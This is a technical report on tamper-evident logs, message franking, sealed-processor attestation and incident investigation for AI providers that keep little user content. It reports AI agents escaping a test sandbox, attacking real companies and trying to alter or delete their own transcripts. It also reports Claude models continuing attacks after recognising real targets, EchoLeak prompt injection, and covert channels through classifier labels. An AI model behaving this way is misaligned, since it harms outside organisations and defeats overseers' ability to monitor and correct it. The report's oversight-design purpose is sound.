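Commitments create a privacy risk that customers may overlook. If a thief publishes a customer's chats today, the customer can say that they are fake, but if the thief also stole the random values and receipts, anyone could verify that the chats are real. The customer can reduce this risk by storing the random values apart from the text. Once it destroys a random value, neither the customer nor a thief can prove what was said.

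Commitments would also be useful for logs that customers hold. If OpenAI's index of the conversations stored with a customer included a commitment to each record, OpenAI's automated checks could detect whether the customer had altered a record.

### Message franking

Facebook faced a version of this problem when it added encrypted conversations to its Messenger app in 2016. It could not read the messages, but it wanted to act on reports of abuse without punishing people for messages they had never sent. Its solution, called message franking after the stamp that a post office puts on a letter, works as follows:

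1. The sender's app picks a random key and uses it to compute a commitment to the message. It encrypts the message and the key together, and sends the commitment alongside.
2. Facebook cannot read the message. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a stamp from the commitment, the names of sender and recipient, and the time, and passes everything on.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that the commitment fits. If it does not, the app rejects the message.
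4. To report abuse, the recipient sends Facebook the message, the random key and the stamp. Facebook checks them and knows that this sender sent exactly these words.

Facebook needs no log for this because it keeps one secret key and the recipient keeps everything else. In *Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption* (2017), Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart gave the first formal account of what such a scheme must guarantee and analysed Facebook's method. They also pointed out that some of the fastest encryption methods do not bind the sender to one message, because a sender can make one encrypted file that decrypts to different contents under different keys. In 2018, Grubbs, Ristenpart and two other colleagues exploited this weakness in Messenger's handling of attachments, which let them send an abusive picture that the recipient saw but could not successfully report.

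Franking depends on a recipient who objects to the message, and a request to an AI model for help with a crime has none. For some kinds of harm, other parties could play the role:

| Possible recipient | What they could prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A user who gets a harmful answer | What the model wrote | The user has to save the answer and the stamp |
| An employer whose staff use the model | What an employee asked | The employer's software has to save a copy of each request |
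| The owner of an outside tool that the model uses | What the model sent to the tool | Works only for calls that pass through the provider |
| A fraud victim who receives text the model wrote | That the model wrote it | The fraudster can remove the stamp before sending the text |

The first row is the most promising. The provider could stamp every answer, and a user who got dangerous medical advice from a model could then prove it, even if the provider had deleted its copy. Franking does little for the worst cases, which are in the last row, such as the 25,000 people who chatted with AI personas on dating apps. An app store could require dating apps to pass the stamps on to their users, but it can't require this of a criminal who sends emails. Franking is therefore much better suited to complaints about what a model wrote than to catching people who misuse it.

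### Records for AI agents

An investigator needs to know which steps an AI agent took and in what order, but the agent may take thousands of steps in a task and may be able to access its own log. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The investigators also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. A provider should therefore store hashes of such records where the agents cannot access them.

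Several recent designs apply hash chains and Merkle trees to agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder stores eight kinds of fact about each action, including what the model proposed, which safety rule checked it, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy. The full record is kept in encrypted storage, and the chain holds only its hash and a few facts such as the time and the tool's name. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared two ways of finding which safety rule had checked a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the recorder's structured fields returned only the correct one. Because they wrote both the incidents and the questions, real investigators would probably see a smaller advantage.

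The length of a record can reveal what kind of event it describes. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) avoids this by giving every record the same number of fixed-length hashes, typically eight to twelve, plus a signature. A long clinical note and a one-word answer then produce records of the same size.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) adds proof of what the agent was allowed to do. The person or company behind the agent signs a mandate that lists which tools the agent may use, within what limits and for how long. A program between the agent and its tools checks each call against the mandate, blocks anything outside it and logs the decision. The program can replace sensitive details in the log with commitments. For example, the log might show that a payment stayed under a €500 limit without naming the recipient.

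A system that answers before writing its log entry can lose the entry in a crash. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) describes a system that returns a signed receipt, which records whether the entry was safely on disk before the answer went out. A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry. Beshane built this version after finding that the released code for an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance figures.

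The table shows which of these designs have been tested. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

| Design | Tested on | Typical time per record |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-size records (Kao) | Up to a million artificial events | 28.4 µs |
| Flight recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Up to 10,000 simulated actions, and 38 real ones by a programming agent | 47.6 µs, compared with 20.3 µs for plain logging |
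| Durable receipts (Beshane) | One computer applying one simple rule | 141.9 µs, or 16,000 µs if each record must reach the disk first |
| Signed mandates (Racioppi) | Not tested; Racioppi gives a plan for doing so | None |
| Black box (Brömme) | Not tested | None |

The processing time is manageable. At 47.6 µs each, the invented provider's 10 million daily records would take one processor about eight minutes. At the flight recorder's 512 bytes each, they would fill about 5 gigabytes a day. But if every record had to be forced onto the disk, Beshane's computer could handle only about 242 requests a second. That is a little over twice the provider's average of 116, so a busy hour could overwhelm it. The provider could spread the work over several logs, or write records to disk in small batches and issue each receipt slightly later.

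Privacy is the weaker part of these designs. Kao hashes each field directly, without specifying a random value, and lets whoever builds the system choose what each field contains. Beshane also hashes requests directly, and warns that the hash does not keep easily guessed fields confidential. A provider that copied either design unchanged would leave the insurer's policy numbers open to guessing.

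### Entries that nobody wrote

A tamper-evident log protects only the entries that reach it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not try to ensure that every event reaches the recorder, and an event that was never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Events can go unrecorded without any dishonesty. When Zhao and colleagues put logging systems under heavy load, Nitro lost almost nothing, but the others lost between 31% and 98% of their entries. An attacker who knew this could flood a system with harmless activity during an attack so that entries recording the attack may be lost. A compromised recorder could also discard the real message and commit to a harmless substitute, as Brömme notes.

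Only a count kept outside the log can expose missing entries. An auditor could compare the tokens in the log with the tokens on the provider's bills. Receipts allow a more exact check, because a customer with 100 receipts for a day can demand 100 inclusion proofs. An auditor can also open ordinary accounts under other names, send requests and check whether each one appears. If the provider loses one entry in 1,000 at random, the chance that 3,000 such requests reveal at least one loss is

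1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This would not catch a provider that removed only the entry for account 48210. The customer's receipt would reveal the removal, but a guilty customer would want the entry gone and have no reason to produce the receipt. If an employee of the provider was helping that customer and removed the charge as well, the bills would match the log and neither side would complain. Detecting the removal would then require someone independent of both to have counted the requests as they arrived.

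An entry can be complete and unaltered but still wrong. If the classifier mistook a security test for an attack, the log preserves the mistaken label. A commitment fixes the words of a prompt that claims "we own this network", but the user may have been lying. The published root shows that an entry existed by a certain minute, but outsiders have only the provider's word for the time written in the entry and for the line recording that misuse check 14 examined the request. To convince outsiders that it ran the check and then deleted the text, the provider needs evidence about its software as well as its log.

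## Showing outsiders that content is not kept

An empty disk does little to prove that a provider has deleted a text, because a copy could be on another disk. Customers therefore have to use indirect evidence to judge a provider's promise not to keep content. The table lists four kinds, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | Whom the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
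| A contract | Nothing technically, but the customer can sue over a breach it discovers | The provider |
| An auditor's report | Missing or badly run controls, in the systems and months the auditor examined | The auditor, and the provider to have shown the auditor everything |
| Encryption keys that the customer holds | Reading stored copies after the customer withdraws the key | The software that unlocks the content, which could make another copy |
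| Hardware that attests to its software, plus a public log of versions | Secretly running software that is not in the log | The processor's maker, the people who inspect the software and whoever guards the machines |

A court can override a contract. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it never had their data.

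An auditor's report covers a defined system and period. For Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), for example, Ernst & Young examined the controls Apple had from May 2025 to April 2026 over the system that sets up its private AI servers. Apple describes such a report as giving "reasonable assurance" that it met its commitments. Auditors check that controls worked but do not follow every prompt, so a forgotten debugging file could still contain prompts.

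Customer-held keys protect stored files, but not a prompt that the model is processing. A provider needs special hardware to show what happens to the prompt during processing.

### Sealed processors and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor. The processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The software inside can still read the text. Remote attestation lets a customer check which software that is before sending anything. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes how this works with AMD processors:

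1. AMD builds a unique secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements. AMD's certificates let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The software creates a pair of keys. It shares the public key and keeps the private key inside the sealed area.
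4. The user's phone sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the version of its own built-in software, and that is tied to the public key and the random number.
5. The phone checks the signature, the random number and the versions. If any of them is wrong, it sends nothing.
6. Otherwise, the phone uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.

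The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show what it does. A provider could truthfully attest to a program that copies every prompt to a disk, so outsiders also need to inspect the program. The provider publishes the hash of each version in a public log before using it, and releases the software itself. Phones reject any version that is not in the log. A researcher can download a version, check its hash and look for code that saves the text or sends it elsewhere. To record one customer's prompts, the provider would have to put the altered software in the log, where researchers could find it.

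This works best if the provider also publishes the source code and anyone who compiles it gets the same hash. Otherwise researchers have to work from machine code, which is much harder to understand.

Every program that handles the readable text has to run in a sealed area. If the invented provider sealed only its misuse classifier and ran the model on ordinary servers, attestation would not rule out copies on those servers.

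### What Apple, Google and WhatsApp publish

Three large consumer services work roughly this way. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute handle AI tasks too demanding for a phone. WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises messages and, since May 2026, runs a private chatbot mode called Incognito Chat.

According to Apple's own description, reproduced on ComputerBase, the company's devices encrypt a request only for servers whose measurement matches a release in its public log. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers check the log for consistency and run a release on a Mac. Apple has also released the source code of some components.

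Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Apple promises to publish all the software that runs there too, and keeps a second log that lists every machine in the Google fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent makers, so an attacker has to defeat more than one maker's security.

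Google publishes less. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google publishes the hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. A phone checks that the server controls a secret key. Google's internal systems give that key only to software they have approved, so the phone's user relies on Google to check its own servers.

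Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps WhatsApp's log. The log covers the server software, the AI models, their standing instructions, the thresholds for automated checks and the approved machines. Eligible researchers can get the software, but Meta keeps the models and instructions private, so researchers can see that a model has changed but not how. The log is a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, and outsiders have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

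A log also has to work. In May 2026, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of WhatsApp's log and found that 30 had never moved past their starting state and ten had not been set up, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). This casts doubt on whether outsiders could verify the software at that time, but it does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

### What independent reviewers found

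The most detailed public reviews concern WhatsApp. Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined its Private Processing system before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report 28 problems, eight of them severe, in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. They found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or that the system kept the data afterwards.

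Several of the problems would have made attestation misleading. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the server loaded some settings after the processor took its measurement. A dishonest employee could have used these settings to load a program that recorded every message, and the signed report would still have looked normal.

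The signed reports also lacked the random number in step 4. An attacker who broke into one sealed area once could have copied its report and keys, then run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems before launch. It fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 working days on the same system. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, list 21 problems, of which Meta fixed 16. One of the 21 would have let an attacker keep using old software with known flaws. The reviewers conclude that users must still trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts it does not publish as source code. Users must also trust Meta not to collude with Cloudflare or with Fastly, which relays requests to hide users' network addresses.

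NCC Group also reviewed Google's system. Its report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still decide to expose their data. Google designs the AI chips and runs the service that approves the software. The reviewers could not confirm everything themselves. They watched on a shared screen as Google crashed three programs to show that a crashing program did not save its memory, and they had to take Google's word that its error messages never contain private data.

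SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* describes a flaw in the first program that runs when an Apple server starts. The flaw, which Apple has fixed, allowed files to be written with full administrator rights. SoftwareSeni links it to a gap in what attestation covers.

Trail of Bits notes that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's sealed environments. The two makers have responded that they did not design these products to withstand such attacks, so providers have to control physical access to the machines. Logs of approved machines, such as Apple's and Meta's, make it harder to add a tampered one unnoticed.

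### How these services handle misuse

A second AI model, running in its own sealed area, checks that WhatsApp's summaries meet Meta's standards. Meta says it designed the system so that the company cannot work out a classifier's verdict, even from the size of the traffic. According to Good Morning America, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the chatbot in Incognito Chat steers users towards helpful information, then refuses to answer and may eventually stop responding.

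Google runs a similar filter in sealed hardware to detect answers that break its policies or contain copyrighted material. In its description, Google does not mention whether a blocked answer leads to a report. Apple does not discuss misuse in the announcement of its expansion.

WhatsApp and Google also try to keep each sender's identity from their servers. Users present anonymous tokens to prove that they may use the service, and other companies relay at least the first contact. This makes it hard for a dishonest employee to pick out one person's requests. But the provider also cannot easily link several suspicious requests to the same person, or identify that person after a crime.

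Such designs can stop a harmful answer, but they give up most of the other three jobs of oversight. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, sees a risk that nobody will be accountable for the AI's answers, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*.

### Letting out only a label

A provider with business customers already knows which account sent each request. It could keep that link and still seal the content:

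1. The customer's software checks the attestation, then sends the encrypted request with its account number.
2. The model and a misuse classifier both run in sealed areas. The classifier reads the prompt and the answer, and can stop the answer.
3. The classifier passes its verdict to a small separate program, the gate. The gate accepts only values from a fixed list, such as "cyber attack, high", and rejects anything else.
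4. The gate sends the label and the account number to the provider's log. The sealed software then erases the text.

The gate should be short enough for outsiders to read in full, and the public log should include the gate's hash and the list of labels.

Even then, content can leak through the labels, because whoever writes the classifier decides when each one appears. A dishonest author could use "fraud, low" to mean that the prompt mentions a merger. The author could also use the labels as a code. Adding "nothing found" to the 80 labels counted earlier makes 81, so each label can carry about 6.3 bits. A 12-character password is 96 bits as plain text. If a customer's software included the password in the opening instructions of every request, the classifier could send it out in pieces over 16 requests. Anyone reading the log would see only an account with some odd flags.

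The provider can reduce this leak by releasing labels less often. The table shows the most the labels could reveal about an average account, which sends 3,000 requests in a 30-day month.

| What the gate releases | Limit per month | Equivalent in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| One of 81 labels for every request | 19,000 bits | 2,400 characters |
| One of 81 labels a day | 190 bits | 24 characters |
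| "Yes" or "no" once a day | 30 bits | Fewer than 4 characters |

With a daily label, the classifier can still stop a harmful answer immediately, because it does so inside the sealed area. But an investigator would learn only that account 48210 had a "cyber attack" label on 3 December, not that the suspicious request came at 02:10. The sealed software would also have to keep each account's most serious result until the end of the day.

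These limits hold only if the gate controls everything that leaves the sealed area. It should send a message of the same length at the same time each day, even when there is nothing to report, because a message sent only after a flag would reveal the flag. The length of the model's answer can also reveal information. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp did not hide the size of its model's output, and Anderson and colleagues found the same weakness at Google. WhatsApp's servers also export numerical counters, which Meta reviews first, without further filtering. A counter could carry a code as easily as a label could. The lengths and tool counts in a content-free log need limits for the same reason.

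Publishing the list of labels does not show what triggers them, and by early September 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed what triggers its own alerts. Researchers could run test prompts through the classifier, and attestation would confirm that customers get the version that was tested. But these tests could easily miss a trigger that responds only to one company's name. If the provider published the whole classifier, attackers could practise against it until they got past it. A confidential review by an outside auditor is a reasonable compromise, and the limit on output size still applies if the auditor misses something.

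### Proving that a check ran

Attestation relies on the processor's maker. A zero-knowledge proof removes that dependence by using mathematics to show that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data that went into it. A provider could use one for its misuse classifier:

1. It publishes a commitment to the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine how the classifier behaves.
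2. When a request arrives, it commits to the text, as it would to settle a later dispute.
3. It runs the classifier and logs the label.
4. It computes a proof that this classifier, given this text, produces this label.
5. It deletes the text. Anyone can check the proof later without seeing the text or the weights.

The fourth step is very slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, the invented provider would need about 104,000 machines running around the clock to prove a classifier of this size on its 10 million daily requests. It would also have to hold each text for an extra 15 minutes. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider such systems impractical for real services, partly because they restrict models to whole-number arithmetic, which modern graphics processors handle inefficiently.

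IMMACULATE reduces the overhead through spot checks. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After the answers arrive, the auditor reveals itself and demands proof that the provider used the model it advertised. Two honest runs of a model can differ slightly because of rounding, so the proof measures how far the probabilities behind each word were from those of a high-precision run, rather than requiring an exact match. A cheaper model produces large differences much more often.

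In tests on four open models, keeping the necessary records slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. Producing the evidence for an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it, so a ten-second answer would need about 1 to 2.5 hours. The prototype produced this evidence in a sealed Intel processor, and a zero-knowledge proof would take substantially more computation. Guo and colleagues calculate that 3,000 audits a day would give at least a 30% chance each day of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of requests, which makes detection almost certain within a month.

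The provider could use spot checks for its misuse classifier too. If it skipped the classifier on one request in 100, proofs for 300 randomly chosen requests would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing this. At zkLLM's speed, those proofs would take one machine about three days. But if the provider skipped the classifier only for a favoured customer with 100 requests a day, the same audit of a day's traffic would have a 0.3% chance of including any of that customer's requests.

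Spot checks also require the provider to keep some data until the auditor has chosen what to check. IMMACULATE stores about a kilobyte per token, and someone could use this data to reconstruct each word the model produced. A provider that promises to keep no content would have to treat this record as content and delete it within minutes.

No proof of this kind can show that the provider deleted the text, because copying a prompt does not change the result of any calculation. Computing on text that stays encrypted throughout would solve the problem, but according to Anderson and colleagues, the known methods are many orders of magnitude too inefficient for AI.

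Sealed hardware with a public log is the strongest evidence of deletion a provider can offer today. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor. A provider that uses other chips might have to redesign its systems. The invented provider could start with the hospitals and law firms that most need the assurance, and give its other customers a contract and an annual audit. Proofs are practical for occasional checks that the provider runs the classifier it claims to run.

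## Investigating an incident after the fact

A provider can prove that a misuse check ran and still not know what somebody did with the model or how that led to harm. An investigator has to reconstruct both, often weeks later, from whatever records the provider, the customer and the victim still have.

### The investigator's questions

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records needed to explain why an AI agent caused harm. They sort the causes into three groups. System factors date from the agent's development, such as faulty training data or a badly written standing instruction. Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are failures in doing the task, such as overlooking a crucial sentence. An investigator who looks for these causes would work through roughly the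 following questions:

1. Did something happen? A report from a victim or an alert has to match some record of use.
2. When? The log needs a time for each request.
3. Which account and which model? It needs identifiers for the user and the session, and the exact model version.
4. What did the user ask? This takes the prompts, along with any standing instructions the model received.
5. What did the model do? The answers and tool calls show this, together with what each tool returned.
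6. Why? The investigator needs the model's written reasoning and the emails, files and web pages it read.
7. Who else was affected? Somebody has to search other sessions for the same method or target.
8. Could it happen again? To replay the incident, the investigator needs the complete input, the same model version and the same settings. A list of later changes shows whether anyone has fixed the cause.

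A provider that deletes content can still keep everything about its own system, including old versions, settings and lists of changes. With these and its content-free log, it can usually tell when something happened and which model version was running, but not what the user wanted or what the model read.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gap with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices don't establish why Copilot followed the instructions. Copilot may have treated them as the user's own, or it may have classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults need different repairs. To tell which one occurred, investigators would need the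 email, the prompts that Copilot's software built from it, and the model's reasoning. A content-free log would show only that the assistant opened an email and wrote an answer of ordinary length.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a set period and extending that period when an investigation needs more time. They would keep the logs longer where agents handle money or have access to people's accounts. They concede that a fuller investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, and suggest that strict rules about who qualifies for it could at least make misuse rarer. They draw on practice in fields such as aviation and do not measure how many AI incidents each kind of record helps explain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent", so for now the best evidence comes from individual cases.

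### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had entered real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. The earliest incidents dated from April.

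Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment. When Claude could not find or reach its fictional target, it attacked real ones.

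Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting and told the organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The table separates what a record of network connections would normally show from what somebody could learn only by reading the transcripts.

| Model | Damage | Network records | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
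| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | Connections to a real company's website | The model wrote in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security firm's stolen credentials | An upload to a public software registry | The model wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then argued that it was in a simulation |
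| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Contact with about 9,000 targets | The model concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Network records alone could have shown much sooner that something had happened. A test environment without internet access should make no outside connections, so a simple alarm for any such connection would have gone off in April. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have examined the network logs more thoroughly.

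Nearly everything after that required the transcripts. They showed that three models had reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Anthropic also used them to choose remedies. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies when the connection turns out to be open. A content-free log would have helped little, because a misuse classifier would have marked almost every run as a cyberattack. Attacking was the task, so the six serious runs would have had the same label as the other 141,000.

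The review therefore supports the case for storing content, because stored content lets people ask questions that the log's designers didn't anticipate. The review also depended on having all the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. A random tenth of the runs would have had a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six.

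Even with the stored text, Anthropic did not know at the end of August how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. It was rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and inspecting their internal calculations. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

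These were also the company's own tests, with no customers' secrets in them. A provider can keep such transcripts for years without breaking a promise to anyone, and it should. The argument is weaker for customer traffic, where the same practice would mean storing hundreds of millions of private exchanges in case a new question comes up. The usual 30-day retention period would also have been too short for this review, which began at least 84 days after the April incidents.

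Content is also more important with customer traffic because the provider may not see the agent's network connections. Anthropic and Irregular could have recorded the connections in their case because the agents ran on machines they controlled. When a customer's agent runs on the customer's own computer, the provider sees only the commands the model writes, which are content.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

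On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). People then reviewed it to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required before contacting the police.

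After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened another account. The company's system for detecting people who return after a ban had missed her.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to notify the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated the question and company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold. Survivors who are suing OpenAI allege that the safety team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI says that the executive named in the lawsuits had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role.

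In both versions, OpenAI had the information and people reviewed it. The problem with the banned account was the decision, or the rule behind it, not the records. O'Leary comes close to saying so in the letter. OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time, and it would have referred the account under the new criteria. With the later account, OpenAI failed to detect that a banned user had returned. Keeping that account's conversations for longer would not have helped, but linking the two accounts through metadata might have.

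Stored conversations allowed other people to reopen the decision. In March, the minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). If OpenAI had kept only labels, it could have recounted the cases but not reassessed them.

In June 2025, the reviewers wanted to know what the user might do, but the lawsuits are also about what ChatGPT wrote back. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December, with limited redactions and with the conversations about weapons and explosives held back for now. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the judge as calling ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with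 mental health problems "a central issue". Mother Jones had already reported that the chatbot advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, a claim that no label describing the user's behaviour could confirm or refute.

The release also shows a drawback of keeping content, since the logs include a troubled teenager's private conversations and were released over OpenAI's opposition. Yet keeping content does not guarantee that everyone with a reason to investigate can see it. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C.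 privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

A school or clinic might have zero data retention for its own chatbot. If a student's messages at such a school triggered an alert, the provider's analyst would see only a label such as "violence, high" and could not tell a plan from a short story. The analyst would have to send the alert to the school and rely on somebody there to read the conversation in time.

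### One misused account under four regimes

Suppose an employee of the customer that holds account 48210 with the invented provider used the account to attack three companies. Between 24 November and 3 December 2026, the employee sent 50 harmful requests a day, 500 in all, among the customer's ordinary work. The targets were a shipping firm on 25 November, a dentist on 30 November and a retailer on 3 December. Only the retailer noticed, and on 28 December it told the provider that somebody had entered its network at 02:12 on 3 December.

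The provider might have any of four kinds of record:

- **Content for 30 days.** The provider stores every prompt and answer, along with metadata and labels.
- **A customer-held log.** The customer stores the same text for 30 days. The provider keeps the metadata and labels.
- **Signals with commitments.** The provider keeps a content-free log with a commitment to each exchange. The customer may or may not have saved the text.
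- **Billing data.** The provider keeps only the account, time, length and model for each request.

| Question | Content for 30 days | Customer-held log | Signals with commitments | Billing data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did something happen? | Yes, the text names the retailer | Probably; the customer can confirm it | Probably; flags fit the time | Unknown |
| When? | Exactly | Exactly | Within five minutes | Times of all requests, with no sign of which were harmful |
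| Which account and model? | Known | Very likely known | Very likely known | One of about 29,000 accounts |
| What did the user ask? | Known from 28 November | The same, if the customer shares it | "Cyber attack", unless the customer saved the text | Unknown |
| What did the model do? | Answers and tool calls are known | The same, if shared | Types of tool, rough lengths, whether the answer stopped | Length of answers |
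| Why? | Partly, from the model's reasoning | The same, if shared | Unknown without the text | Unknown |
| Who else was affected? | The dentist, but not the shipping firm | The same, if shared | Linked accounts, but no targets | Unknown |
| Could it happen again? | Staff can replay the prompts | The same, if shared | Staff can test only invented prompts | Unknown |

An investigator can do little with billing data. If traffic is even through the day, about 29,000 accounts send at least one request in any five-minute period. The investigator could shorten the list by looking for customers who seldom work at night, but many of them will have software that runs around the clock.

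The content-free log works much better. Its labels leave only about 35 harmless requests to check from those five minutes, and the investigator can then look at each account's history. An innocent account is wrongly flagged about three times a month. Even if the check caught only 30% of the employee's requests, account 48210 would be flagged about 150 times in ten days. The coded network address would match the customer's office, which points to an insider rather than a thief with a stolen key. The provider can therefore find the account without any text, as long as its check recognises some of the attack.

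With only a content-free log, though, the provider can't find the other victims. The dentist doesn't know about the break-in, and the dentist's name isn't in the log. This may be the most serious loss, because the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything either. If the provider kept content for thirty days, it could warn the dentist but not the shipping firm, because the conversations from 25 November would have expired three days before the retailer called. After 2 January, the rest of the text would be gone too, leaving only metadata and labels.

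If the customer holds the log, what an investigation finds depends on the customer. If the employee told colleagues that the work was a security test, a manager who reads the conversations will find three companies' names and no contract with any of them, and can pass these on, but a manager who fears a lawsuit may prefer not to look. If a check refers 30% of harmful requests, a store that holds only the referred exchanges and a small random sample, as in OpenAI's system, will contain about 90 of the 300 harmful requests that have not expired, and those might still name the dentist.

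Automated checks could also search every customer's store for the retailer's network address and return only a list of matching accounts. That would find the culprit quickly, with little loss of privacy for anyone else. But, as with Apple's photo-matching plan, a government could demand a search for something else, such as a journalist's name. The provider would need to limit in advance which searches the software accepts, and outsiders would need a way to confirm that limit.

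### Keeping content only after a flag

The provider could delete text by default and start keeping an account's text once its checks find something suspicious. Anthropic already does this for individual conversations and may keep a flagged one for up to two years, even under a ZDR agreement. Keeping only the flagged conversation loses the harmless-looking steps before and after it, so retaining everything from the account for a while is more useful.

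Suppose the trigger is the daily count of classifier hits, and an account like 48210 reaches the threshold on 80% of days. Once an account reaches it, the provider keeps the account's text for the next 30 days and holds each exchange for 90 days. The text from the employee's first day is never kept, and on average another quarter of a day passes before the count reaches the threshold. The provider therefore keeps, on average, the text from 8.75 of the ten days, or about 440 of the 500 requests. The table compares this with ordinary storage on 28 December, and with an employee who spreads the same requests over ten accounts that are also used for ordinary work.

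| Arrangement | Harmful requests kept, one account | Harmful requests kept, ten accounts | All requests stored at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for 30 days | 300 | 300 | 300 million |
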